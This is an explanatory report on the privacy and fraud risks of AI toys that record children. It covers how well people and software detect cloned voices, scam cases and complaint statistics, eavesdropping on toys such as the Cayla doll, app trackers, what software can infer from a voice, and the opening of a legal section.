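In the largest test, an online game, 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that players caught 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as in a similar game in 2021. They caught 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial systems, which anyone can use. They correctly identified 64.1% of real speech, down from 72.7% in the earlier game. People who have learned to distrust recordings may therefore also dismiss a real recording of a child.

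Expertise helps people detect cloned speech only somewhat. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for the police. The examiners detected 65% of the English sentences fully cloned with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, and 63% of those in Czech, the language they work in. In Czech, one examiner accepted every genuine sentence but caught only 4 of 16 cloned ones, while the other caught all 16 but also called 11 of 16 genuine sentences fake. The examiners outperformed ordinary listeners on English clones from ElevenLabs, scoring 0.79 against 0.48 on a measure that combines catching fakes with avoiding false alarms.

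Practice does little to help people identify artificial voices. Players in the online game, who learned the right answer after each round, improved from 67% to 71% and then levelled off. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but not how well the listeners could identify them.

Most of these experiments used systems from 2024 or earlier, so they probably underestimate how good the best current clones are. But they cloned adults' voices, for which the models have far more training data, so they may overestimate how well software can clone a child's voice.

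### Would a parent notice?

None of these tests asked parents to judge a clone of their own young child. The closest evidence concerns adults who knew the speaker, and it is mixed.

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared 47 people who heard clones of themselves and a friend with 47 people who knew neither speaker. The strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, depending on how accurate they thought the copy was. The strangers probably preferred the clones because cloning models pull accents and speaking styles towards a norm, which a friend may hear as a loss of character.

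In an experiment that Gohsen and colleagues describe, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. Knowing a voice evidently isn't enough to detect a clone reliably. It may even make a good copy more persuasive, because listeners hear what they expect to hear.

A parent knows a child's voice far better than a student knows a professor's, and knows which words the child gets wrong. The clones in the Fraunhofer study had tidier speech than real children, an error a parent might catch. Parents would probably be better than strangers at spotting a clone in a long, calm recording. They would have much less to judge by if they heard only a few words over a bad phone line, perhaps with crying. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips and unscripted speech both helped listeners tell real voices from clones.

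Grandparents and other relatives may hear the child less often. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection (2026)* cites an earlier game-based study in which older participants were easier to deceive. Müller and Choong found no meaningful effect of age in the newer game, but they compared people aged 18 to 49, which leaves out most grandparents.

### Can software detect the clone?

Detection software identifies familiar types of fake speech better than people do. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from systems that work like language models, which include many popular open-source cloning tools.

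Detectors' performance drops much further on unfamiliar recordings. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 sets of recordings. It reports each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss fakes as often as it raises false alarms. The best open-source detector's rate was 0.23% on one older set and 34% on another. The best commercial product averaged about 3%, so good detection is possible, but families don't normally have such a product checking their calls. Adding echo to recordings raised the error rates of three leading open-source detectors by about half, which matters because speech recorded in an ordinary room has some echo.

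Hardly anyone has measured how well detectors of cloned speech perform on children's voices. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) breaks down results by age, using cloned speech from 50 speakers at the European Parliament. The five detectors tested generally did worse on the oldest voices, with equal error rates of 6% to 16% for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 10% to 20% for those aged 70 or over. This trend doesn't imply that detectors would do best on children, because the youngest group starts at 20 and a child's pitch and resonances lie largely outside the adult range.

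The missing figures can't simply be calculated from existing collections. In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) audited 39 sets of fake speech and found that information about speakers' ages was largely absent. Some researchers have begun to work on age, but *Bridging the Age Gap* (2026) deals with elderly speakers. A detector trained on adults could miss a cloned child's voice or flag a real one as artificial. King points out that all detectors mislabel some genuine speech, and this seems likely to happen with unusual voices.

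### How long does a clip resemble the child?

A child's voice changes with growth, so a stolen recording gradually becomes less useful for impersonation. As the vocal tract lengthens, its resonances fall and vowels sound less childlike. Pitch also falls towards the adult range, from the 200 to 500 Hz that Jain and colleagues give for children. Speech habits can change even faster. A four-year-old who says "pasketti" may have stopped by five, and a clone that keeps the old pronunciation or rhythm will sound like a younger child.

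A child's voice changes most sharply at puberty. The larynx grows quickly, especially in boys, whose pitch typically drops by about an octave, which halves the frequency (from 260 Hz to 130 Hz, for example). Girls' voices usually fall by only a few notes, but their resonances and speaking style also change. No one can tell exactly from a clip recorded before puberty how the adult voice will sound. Someone could lower the pitch of an old clone, but would have to guess at the other changes.

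No one seems to have measured how quickly a clone of a child's voice stops convincing people as the child grows. For a small child, a reasonable guess is that a clip stays close to the real voice for some months and becomes noticeably out of date within a year or two. An older child's voice may be stable for longer, until puberty begins. But a relative who last spoke to the child two years ago may find an old voice more familiar than the current one.

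The girl of about four whose CloudPets message Troy Hunt played in 2017 would now be about thirteen. A clone made from that message would probably still sound about four, so anyone who had spoken to her recently would have good reason to doubt it. A child who still talks to a toy every day lacks this protection, because if somebody keeps the audio, they have a recent sample of the child's voice.

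## How likely are criminals to clone voices taken from toys?

The chance is very small for any one child. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a criminal cloned a voice from a toy's recordings, and anyone who wants a child's voice can usually get it more easily from a family's public videos. But there is little history to judge from. The largest known exposure of toy recordings, at CloudPets, came in 2016–17, before software that clones a voice from a few seconds of speech was widely available, and criminals have had few chances to exploit such a collection since then.

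### What the fraud would require

The most plausible fraud is a phone call in which a relative hears what sounds like the child crying for help and a stranger demands money. To do this with a voice taken from a toy, a criminal would have to obtain the child's raw audio, identify the child, find a relative's phone number, make the call convincing and collect the money.

Most of the known breaches would not have given a criminal the audio needed to clone a child's voice. Of the five toy makers whose data outsiders reached, only the owner of CloudPets exposed families' recordings in large numbers. The other four exposed mainly text, account details or, in Miko's case, a synthetic voice.

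A toy account usually names the child, but the recordings may also include parents, siblings and visitors. A criminal could sort the recordings by ear, or with software that groups similar voices, and assume the most frequent young voice belongs to the named child. That guess would often be right, though siblings close in age may share a toy and sound alike.

Toy accounts normally hold a parent's email address, but this fraud needs a phone number. VTech's files contained parents' names and home addresses, which someone could probably have used to find a number. Bondu's profiles included the names of family members, but Thacker mentioned no contact details for them when describing the flaw. Family-emergency scammers have long targeted grandparents, many of whom have no account with the toy company.

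A breach could greatly help a criminal prepare a scam call, because recordings can be used to clone the child's voice and transcripts might include a pet's name or the date of a holiday. Neither reveals where the child is during the call, which the parent of a five-year-old usually knows or can find out by ringing the school. A young child also can't plausibly have crashed a car or landed in jail, the usual stories in these scams, so the criminal would probably have to claim a kidnapping. That requires only a few seconds of the child's voice before a stranger takes over. But recordings of calm play don't include that child sounding terrified, so the software would have to base the crying on other people's voices.

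Stealing recordings from a toy company doesn't give a thief a way to collect money from a scam. Organised scammers already have ways to receive payments that banks can't easily reverse, but a lone intruder who stumbles on the company's database probably doesn't, and so would need to sell the recordings to someone who does. This is conceivable, since copies of CloudPets account data did reach people who trade in stolen data.

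### Confirmed clones and suspected ones

The best-known case of a suspected clone is that of Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, Arizona, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. Gizmodo reports that she answered a call from an unknown number that January and heard what she thought was her 15-year-old daughter, Brie, sobbing that she had been kidnapped. The caller demanded $1 million, and DeStefano was prepared to hand over $50,000, according to The Sociable's *‘There’s no limit to the depth of evil AI can enable’* (2023). Then she heard from her husband, who was safe with Brie. The police called it a prank because nobody had been kidnapped and no money had been paid.

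Nobody seems to have published a recording or a forensic analysis of the call, although Courthouse News states as fact that AI generated the voice, and the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) describes DeStefano as the victim of a "deepfake". Her recognition of the voice is good evidence that it sounded like Brie to her, but it can't establish how the callers produced it, because a terrified parent might also mistake an actor's sobs for her daughter's. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* reports that Brie had no public social media accounts but had given interviews about school and sports, which could have supplied the audio for a clone.

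In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Schildhorn (2023), a Philadelphia lawyer, described a call in February 2020 from what sounded like his adult son, who said he was under arrest after a car crash. Accomplices posing as a defence lawyer and a court clerk then asked for $9,000, to be paid at bitcoin kiosks. Schildhorn was driving to the bank when his son made a video call to show that he was fine. Schildhorn told the senators that cloning was "the only conclusion I can come up with", but an impersonator is also a reasonable explanation. The voice replied when he promised to call back, and cloning software in 2020 was poorly suited to live conversation.

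The most recent of these cases cost the victim money. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, got a call that May and heard what sounded like her 37-year-old daughter having a panic attack. The caller said a drug cartel was holding the daughter. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day. The headline presents the cloning as fact, but the police are still investigating, and the evidence in the article is again that a mother recognized a voice.

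Fraud with cloned voices does happen. Arshad also recounts the 2024 case of a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out about $25.6 million after a video call on which every colleague was a deepfake. The evidence in this case is stronger than what a family's brief, unrecorded phone call usually leaves, because the worker saw and heard several impostors at length and the police described the case publicly.

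### What the complaint figures and surveys measure

Losses from cloned-voice calls to families appear small beside other AI-related fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. It is unclear whether that figure covers all distress scams or only those with suspected voice clones, but either way, cloned-voice distress calls would account for less than 1% of the AI-related losses.

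All these figures depend on what complainants believed. Some people will have mistaken a good human impersonator for AI, and others will have lost money to a cloned voice without suspecting it was one.

The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). Most of these scams did not involve relatives. In a separate announcement, the FTC (2026) attributed nearly $1 billion of the losses to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as the government.

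The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) separately counts reports of people posing as family or friends. There were 37,340 in 2022, 33,759 in 2023 and 34,377 in 2024, when they made up about 4% of all imposter reports. The FTC does not verify the reports, and they cover impersonation by any means, not just voice cloning. Still, the count should have risen if cloning had led to a wave of calls to families, and it fell slightly between 2022 and 2024.

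However, official counts miss most scams. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,173 US adults for the Stop Scams Alliance, with funding from companies including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta. Only 13% of the scams respondents described had reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Respondents said 12% of the scams included AI or a deepfake, which covers fake pictures and videos as well as voices, but Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect.

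Truecaller, a company that sells call screening, reports a much higher figure. Its *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) found that 29.7% of 1,614 US adults had received a deepfake call in the past year that imitated a relative, a celebrity or a public figure. The question counts recorded messages from fake politicians together with pleas from fake relatives, and few people who get such a call can know how the voice was made. Truecaller also found that 24.8% of adults had lost money to scam calls or texts, whereas Gallup found that 6% had lost money to scams of any kind in 2025. Gallup's sampling was more rigorous, so Truecaller's figures are probably too high.

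Complaints to one consumer group suggest a smaller problem. In the National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026), 1.62% of 1,376 complaints, or about 22, were about scammers posing as family or friends, with a median loss of $434. These complaints come only from people who chose to write in, so they can't show how common the scam is nationally.

### Why a toy would be hard to identify as the source

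The lack of any known case involving a toy is only partly reassuring, because investigators can rarely trace a clone to the recording it was made from. Victims seldom record the scam call, so there is usually nothing to analyse. Even a recording of the call might not reveal the source, because cloning software generates new sound instead of replaying the original clip, and a toy's recording and a birthday video of the same child could produce much the same voice. A commercial cloning service might have a record of what a customer uploaded, but a criminal can avoid leaving one by running open-source software on a private computer.

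Few investigations would get that far anyway. The Philadelphia police told Schildhorn that they would not get involved because he had lost no money. The FBI told him that the scammers used untraceable phones and that nobody could recover a bitcoin payment. Parents may also have no reason to suspect a toy. The owner of CloudPets never told them about the exposed data, and a family who had posted a few videos online would suspect the videos.

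Criminals also had few real opportunities during the years without a known case. When CloudPets exposed its 2.2 million messages, an ordinary criminal could not have cloned a child's voice from one of them. Once that became practical, the known breaches at toy companies mostly involved text. Nobody yet knows what would happen if a large collection of children's recordings leaked today.

### Easier ways to get a voice, or to do without one

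A criminal who wants a child's voice can start with the videos that families post on Instagram or TikTok, without hacking anything. The video shows who is speaking, the caption may give a name, and the account often leads to the parents and grandparents. The criminal can also choose a family that looks wealthy, or one whose posts show that the child is away from home.

The software isn't much of an obstacle either. Arshad describes a 2025 assessment in which the magazine publisher Consumer Reports tried six cloning products. Four let the researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio, with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. The user only had to tick a box claiming the legal right to clone the voice.

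Many scammers don't need a cloned voice. A caller can sob over a bad line and wait for the frightened parent to say a child's name. This works on anyone with a child, so a gang can call thousands of numbers without researching the families. Cloning a voice is only worthwhile if it raises the success rate enough to justify the time spent on each target. The FBI has also warned about criminals who use altered "proof-of-life" media in false kidnappings, and an edited photograph may frighten a parent as much as a voice does.

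### What a toy database has that public videos lack

Connected toys are a particular worry mainly because toy companies' databases include children whose parents never post videos of them. A company's server may hold the only recordings of such a child outside the home.

A toy company may also hold the voice in the same system as the child's name and birthday and a parent's contact details. A criminal using public videos has to assemble this information family by family, whereas one break-in at a toy company could supply it for hundreds of thousands of families. Software could then transcribe the recordings, discard the noisy ones and group the rest by speaker, so each additional family might take little extra work.

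This argument is convincing about the value of the data but less convincing about what criminals would do with it. The people who seem to have held the CloudPets database to ransom apparently wanted one bitcoin from the company, and demanding that is a simpler crime than scamming parents by phone. Scammers who choose their victims for convenience also don't need the cautious families, because so many others post videos. The database is most useful to someone targeting a particular family, such as a stalker or an extortionist with a wealthy target. If that family has posted nothing, the toy's recordings may be the only ones available.

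### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show which of these uncertainties matters most. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions. Each column multiplies four probabilities to estimate the chance that a criminal will use a toy's recordings to make a cloned-voice call to a particular child's family in a given year.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach: a criminal copies data from the toy's maker that year | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
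| Readable audio: the data includes a clear recording of the child | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Linkage: the criminal can match the voice to a relative's phone number | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Use: the criminal clones the voice and calls this family | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Result for one child in one year** | **1 in 40 billion** | **1 in 2.5 million** | **1 in 800** |

The middle value for audio is based on the five known incidents, one of which exposed children's recordings in bulk. The middle value for use is based on two assumptions. Whoever holds the data has a 1% chance of attempting this fraud, and someone who attempts it would call a tenth of the families within reach.

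If each of the roughly 22 million AI toys sold in 2025 belonged to a different child, the middle column would imply about nine calls a year worldwide. The high column would imply 27,500 a year, and the low column about one every 1,800 years. Many of these calls would fail to extract any money.

The estimate depends most on the chance that criminals would use the recordings. This is the smallest of the four factors in the low and middle columns, and the least certain. Its high value is 10,000 times its low value, compared with 50 times for linkage and 10 times each for breach and audio. Better information about toy companies' security would therefore narrow the estimate only a little. The best reason to think that few criminals would bother is that they can take voices from public videos or run scams that need no cloned voice.

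The average of nine calls a year can mislead, because a breach affects all of a company's customers at once. The realistic pattern is many years with no calls and perhaps one very bad year. If a maker with 800,000 accounts lost clear audio of every child, the criminal could reach 80,000 families at the middle value for linkage. Calling a tenth of them would mean 8,000 calls.

Toy makers can't control whether criminals choose this fraud, but they have a lot of control over the audio. A company that truly keeps no recordings brings the audio factor close to zero, which lowers the result whatever the other three values are.

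### Other ways to misuse the voices

A criminal might also clone a parent's voice from a toy's recordings and use it to deceive the child, for example by taking over the toy and giving the child instructions in that voice. Researchers have shown that outsiders could connect to a CloudPets toy over Bluetooth and could change what an Eiliko robot said from a distance, but nobody has reported an attack through a toy that used a parent's cloned voice. The clone might add little, because a child who treats the toy as a friend may already do what it says in its own voice.

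Harassment is another possible use of cloned voices. The FBI counted 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI in 2025, out of 21,557 in all. People aged 17 or under filed 355 AI-related complaints of every kind. The FBI doesn't report how many involved a voice. A bully who wants to fake a classmate's speech can record the child at school, so a toy company's server is an unlikely source.

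Sexualised synthetic material is the most serious of these misuses, and toy recordings could contribute to it if an offender added a child's cloned voice to generated images or video. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, again without separating voices from pictures. Here too, an offender can take a voice from public videos instead of a toy. But this crime doesn't require a relative's phone number, a believable story or a payment, so most of the obstacles to telephone fraud don't prevent it. The family might also never find out.

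## What surveillance does a listening toy make possible?

Parents and toy companies can already read or hear much of what children say to connected toys. Researchers and regulators have shown that a stranger near the house could listen through some toys, though nobody seems to have documented a case of this happening. Advertising trackers in toy apps collect data about families, but probably not the conversations themselves. No government is known to have obtained a toy's recordings.

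Surveillance takes less effort than telephone fraud with a cloned voice. Anyone with access only has to listen or read, and the family may never find out.

### A stranger outside the house

My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, and i-Que, a robot, both came from the Hong Kong company Genesis. They answered children's questions about things like sums and the weather, according to Sophos News' *Cayla doll too eavesdroppy to put under the Christmas tree, says France* (2017). Cayla worked much like a wireless headset. Its microphone sent the child's speech over Bluetooth to an app on a parent's phone, and the app sent it over the internet to speech-recognition servers.

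Most Bluetooth devices require a code or a button press before they accept a new phone, but the Cayla doll required neither. Anyone within range could connect a phone, hear the room through the doll's microphone and talk to the child through its loudspeaker. The Norwegian Consumer Council publicised the problem in December 2016. According to BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017), a statement from the federation of European consumer groups, the council found that both toys failed basic standards of security and privacy.

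Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned the Cayla doll in February 2017 as a concealed surveillance device. It relied on section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers an object that passes for something else or for an everyday item. This disguise or the way the object works must also make it particularly suitable for secretly listening to private speech or taking pictures. The agency therefore didn't need to show that anyone had used a Cayla to eavesdrop. It left criminal liability to prosecutors.

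In later Christmas shopping advice, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) stated the rule more simply, saying that a toy is illegal if someone elsewhere can secretly access its microphone or camera. A toy that sends speech to its maker only while a child holds down a button would seem to pass. A toy that listens to the whole room whenever it is on is harder to judge, because a visitor may not realise it contains a microphone.

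The US privacy group EPIC reported that the German agency had told parents to destroy the doll. The agency's written announcement was milder. In it, the agency said it assumed parents would make sure the doll posed no risk, planned no action against them and had not asked shops who had bought one. BEUC complained that the ban left buyers with nothing and that they would struggle to get compensation. But according to EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017), shops across Europe had withdrawn the doll and were offering refunds, so a buyer's chances of getting money back probably depended on the shop.

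France treated Cayla as a data-protection problem. Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys* says the French regulator, the CNIL, carried out online inspections in January and November 2017 and sent Genesis a questionnaire. The CNIL reported that a person nine metres away, outside the building, could pair a phone with the toy and listen. It also objected that Genesis had not told families it was sending conversations to a supplier outside the European Union. The law firm CMS dates the CNIL's decision to 20 November 2017 and says Genesis had two months to comply.

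Germany removed the doll from sale, but France gave Genesis a chance to fix its toys. According to IAPP's *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company*, the French case ended after Genesis dealt with several of the problems and the CNIL checked the company's claims. The regulator concluded that using the toys no longer involved any processing of data covered by the French law.

In a July 2017 consumer notice, the FBI warned that internet-connected toys with microphones could record conversations within earshot, and that someone could use a child's location and known interests to gain the child's trust. It advised parents to look up known security problems, use only trusted Wi-Fi, check whether a toy's Bluetooth link required a PIN, and switch the toy off when nobody was playing with it. The notice did not describe an attack on any particular family.

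Toys with similar weaknesses remain on sale. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the security firm 7ASecurity to try to hack ten popular connected toys, and it found widespread security and privacy flaws. According to Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025), an attacker could take over a toy's speaker on an insecure Wi-Fi network, or control a Bluetooth toy from within pairing range. The ten products included a paper aeroplane and a puzzle cube, so the results are weak evidence of how many toys a stranger could listen through.

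As with CloudPets, an eavesdropper using Bluetooth has to be near the toy, which is easier for a neighbour or a former partner than for a criminal abroad.

### Company staff and contractors

A toy-company employee can read children's conversations with just a login to the system that stores them. Everyone at Bondu had one, so staff access to transcripts is well documented. There is less evidence about who listens to the audio.

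Consumer groups complained to the FTC about Cayla's audio in December 2016. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children* (2017), they alleged that Genesis and its speech-recognition supplier, Nuance, had unfairly and deceptively collected, used and shared recordings of children's voices. The allegation concerned how the companies handled the recordings and doesn't establish that any employee played them.

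Listening toys use the same kind of speech recognition as smart speakers. In 2019 Amazon, Google and Apple acknowledged that staff or contractors listened to samples of recordings from their voice assistants to check how accurately the software had recognized the speech. Toy companies have at least as much reason to do this, since speech recognition makes more mistakes with children. Amazon was later penalized for keeping children's Alexa recordings, which shows that a company may also keep such audio for much longer than parents expect.

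Researchers at the University of Basel noticed that a toy that uses ChatGPT was transmitting a stream of data that looked like audio. In the university's *How smart toys spy on kids*, the cybersecurity professor Isabel Wagner speculates that the company might want to improve its speech recognition for children's voices. That would be a legitimate purpose, but it could mean that engineers listen to children at play.

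### Advertisers and data brokers

The Bundesnetzagentur warned in 2017 that a company could use a doll like Cayla to advertise directly to the child or the parents. The Norwegian Consumer Council had already found that Cayla came with lines praising Disney films. This kind of advertising requires control over what the toy says, but no data about the child.

An advertiser or data broker (a company that compiles and sells information about people) needs a steady supply of data to build a profile. One source is a tracker, a piece of another company's software that a developer includes in an app. In June 2026 the technology site Cybernews examined the Android companion apps of ten robotic and AI toys, including Miko, Loona and Sphero, and counted the permissions each app declared and the trackers it contained. The table gives the counts from TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are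 tracking users*, with a likely everyday use for each.

| Permission or tracker | Apps, out of 10 | Likely everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Precise location | 10 | Finding the toy over Bluetooth |
| Bluetooth scanning | 8 | Finding the toy over Bluetooth |
| Microphone | 6 | Voice commands or calls |
| Camera | 5 | Video or scanning a setup code |
| Any tracker | 7 | Crash reports and usage statistics |
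| Advertising and profiling trackers | 2 | None needed for play |
| Location tracker | 1 (Loona) | None needed for play |

Half of the permissions were ones that Android classes as "dangerous", which means only that they open private data or sensors and require the user's approval. Android also required location access for Bluetooth scanning until 2021, so some of the requests may be left over from older versions. The advertising and profiling trackers are harder to justify.

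TechRadar's claim that AI toys have been building behavioural profiles of their users goes further than these counts support. A declared permission shows what an app may ask to do, not what it has sent, and the microphone permission covers the parent's phone rather than the toy. The child's speech normally bypasses the phone, so a tracker in the app would record how a parent uses the app but not the child's conversation with the toy. Several of the products, such as Sphero and LEGO's Spike, are programmable robots for teaching children to code and don't hold open conversations.

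Tracking through a toy's app is well documented and can do harm. The US case against the robot maker Apitor concerned another company's software, which collected children's locations through Apitor's app. But nobody seems to have documented a data broker selling transcripts from an AI toy. To get them, a broker would need a deal with the toy company or one of its suppliers, or a stolen copy.

### What software can infer from a voice

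Software can use a voice recording to estimate who is speaking, roughly how old they are, how they feel and perhaps whether they are ill. Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others, and most are less reliable for children.

Identity is the best studied of the things a voice recording can reveal, but the usual term, "voiceprint", makes identification sound more reliable than it is. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to classified work at Bell Laboratories during the Second World War, when engineers wanted to recognise enemy radio operators. They knew that recordings of one person varied with mood, microphone and occasion. They also proposed collecting figures on how common each vocal feature was, because a feature shared by many people is weak evidence that two recordings come from the same person.

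The physicist Lawrence Kersta dropped most of these precautions when he promoted voiceprints in 1962. He reported that people comparing charts of speech identified the right speaker 99.65% of the time. But his test used isolated words recorded around the same time, and the right speaker was always among the candidates. Someone trying to identify a child from a toy's recording would have none of these advantages.

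A voice match raises the odds that two recordings come from the same person but doesn't prove it, and its reliability depends on how many people might have been speaking. Suppose, for illustration, that software accepts 95% of pairs of recordings from the same person and 5% of pairs from different people. If someone compares an unknown child's recording with the voices of 50,000 toy owners, including that child, the software will probably accept the right one along with about 2,500 others. If the recording must have come from one of four people in a house, each equally likely to have spoken, a match with one of them is right about 86% of the time. The same software could therefore tell a girl from her brother fairly well but be almost useless for finding her in a national database.

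Yang and colleagues argue that a high score in one test shows only that software can tell those speakers apart under those conditions. A new microphone, a different way of speaking or the speaker's age can all reduce its accuracy. Age is a particular problem with children because a stored sample soon goes out of date. The review also cites research showing that speaker embeddings contain more than the speaker's identity. A company that keeps an embedding only so that a toy can recognise its owner may therefore be storing other information about the child without realising it.

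Software can usually distinguish a young child's voice from an adult's because their pitch and resonances differ so much. It is much less reliable at distinguishing a six-year-old from a seven-year-old. That limitation matters little to a toy company, which often already has the child's birthday on file.

Emotion is harder to detect, and the test most like a child talking to an AI toy is old. Researchers in Germany recorded 51 children aged 10 to 13 giving orders to Sony's robot dog Aibo, which a hidden operator sometimes made disobey. In a 2009 competition to classify the emotion in the children's speech, the best entry separated negative emotion from everything else with about 70% accuracy, averaged over the two categories. Guessing would give 50%. With five categories, the best result was about 42%, compared with 20% for guessing. Current software should do better, but many AI toys are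 for much younger children, and it is hard to check what a four-year-old really felt.

Researchers have also linked features of adult speech to Parkinson's disease and depression, mostly by comparing diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers. These studies are weak evidence that a recording could be used to diagnose a child who is playing on the floor with the television on. Any listener can hear a stammer or a bad cold. For most other conditions, a transcript probably reveals more than the sound does, because the child may mention an inhaler or a hospital visit.

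Sellers promise such inferences anyway. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 155 child-safety groups and experts objected to toys on Amazon and eBay, some of them advertised as able to track a child's emotional growth. Common Sense Media found that features advertised as assessing a child's development were often inaccurate. A wrong inference can still cause harm if somebody acts on it, such as a parent who comes to believe that a cheerful child is withdrawn.

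### Governments

A government could order a toy company to hand over stored recordings, or an intelligence agency could break into the company's servers. In 2017, prosecutors in Arkansas sought recordings from a murder suspect's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Amazon resisted at first but handed them over after the suspect agreed. Prosecutors could make a similar request to a toy company. An AI toy may be even more useful to investigators, because its server can hold months of dated conversation from inside a home, though they can get only what the company has kept.

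The Cayla complaint concerned a less direct kind of government involvement. According to AFP's *'Spy' toys face complaints from EU, US watchdogs* (2016), the consumer groups asked the FTC to investigate Nuance and stop it from using children's speech to improve products it sold to military, government and law enforcement agencies. Nuance replied that it did not share one customer's voice data with another. This did not fully address the complaint, because a company can train software on children's voices and sell the software without sharing the recordings.

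The groups were concerned that families had unknowingly helped to improve surveillance technology. Even if they were right, this would not have let an agency listen to a particular child. An agency that obtained a large collection of toy recordings and searched it for one child's voice would get false matches, so it would do better to search the account details for a name.

### Siblings and visitors

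A parent who sets up a toy can agree to recordings of their own child, but not to recordings of a visiting friend, whose parents may not know the toy exists, or of a babysitter on the phone in the next room. The Bundesnetzagentur mentioned other people's conversations when it banned Cayla, and CMS notes that the French case also covered information about the people around the child.

How often this happens depends mainly on what makes the toy start recording. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its *Trouble in Toyland 2026* report. Two of them, Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice. PIRG had found the same behaviour in Grok the year before, and it had evidently continued despite a year of criticism.

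Ropet also has a camera, and it photographed a researcher unexpectedly. It took some of these photos in "Minor Mode", which the company claims prevents the toy from taking new ones, so a parent could not have relied on that setting to protect a visiting child.

Bystanders may also struggle to get a company to delete their data, because their words are stored in somebody else's account, probably under the name of the child who owns the toy. The company could find a visitor's remarks by comparing voices, but it would first need to keep the audio and a sample of the visitor's voice, and so collect more data about someone who never consented. The simplest protection is a toy that records only while someone holds down a button, although it still picks up people talking in the background.

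Attributing speech to the wrong person can also distort the profile of the child who owns the toy. If a girl's older brother tells her toy that he hates school, a system that attributes all speech to the toy's owner may record that she hates school.

### Should parents read the transcripts?

Parents need the least technical access of anyone, since they only have to open the app. Toy companies promote this access as a safety feature. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that Curio encourages parents to monitor conversations and track insights. In a 2017 notice, the FBI also advised parents to closely monitor children's activity through a toy's app where possible.

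The best argument for reading transcripts is that AI toys sometimes give dangerous answers. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives at home and explained how to light a match. A young child can't be expected to recognise this as bad advice, and may not mention it to anyone. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told NPR in a statement that it was "ridiculous" to expect young children to avoid the potential harm themselves. She was arguing against the toys altogether, but for a family that already has one, her point is also a reason for an adult to check what it says.

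The argument against letting parents read these conversations is that a child may tell a toy something precisely because it isn't a parent. This hardly matters for a three-year-old, since most parents overhear nearly everything a child that age says. A twelve-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy and may feel betrayed on learning that a parent has read months of private conversation. The risk is much greater when the child is afraid of the parent, because a parent who is violent at home could read what the child told the toy about it. If the parents are separated, a toy that travels with the child could also let one of them read about what goes on in the other's home.

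Monitoring also works less well than it appears to. Common Sense Media's testers found that transcripts had gaps and alerts came late, and the organisation advises parents to watch and talk to their child rather than rely on the app. A parent who trusts the app might pay less attention than one who doesn't have it.

Much of the disagreement is about the child's age and whether children know that their parents can read the conversations. Telling the child removes most of the deception, although it will probably also stop an older child from confiding in the toy. Alerts about dangerous topics would intrude less than full transcripts, but they would have to be more reliable than Bondu's.

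Parental access also affects how much other people can see. A company that offers parents three months of conversations has to store them somewhere. If it stores them on its own server in a readable form, its staff can read them, and so can anyone who breaks into the server.

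## What does the law require of companies that record children?

Companies may record children through toys in both the United States and the European Union, and may keep the transcripts and a measurement of the child's voice. A US company generally needs a parent's permission first, must publish how long it will keep the data, and must protect it. EU law protects people of every age and also regulates the toy's security. Neither system sets a maximum number of days for keeping what a child said.

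### Who has to follow COPPA

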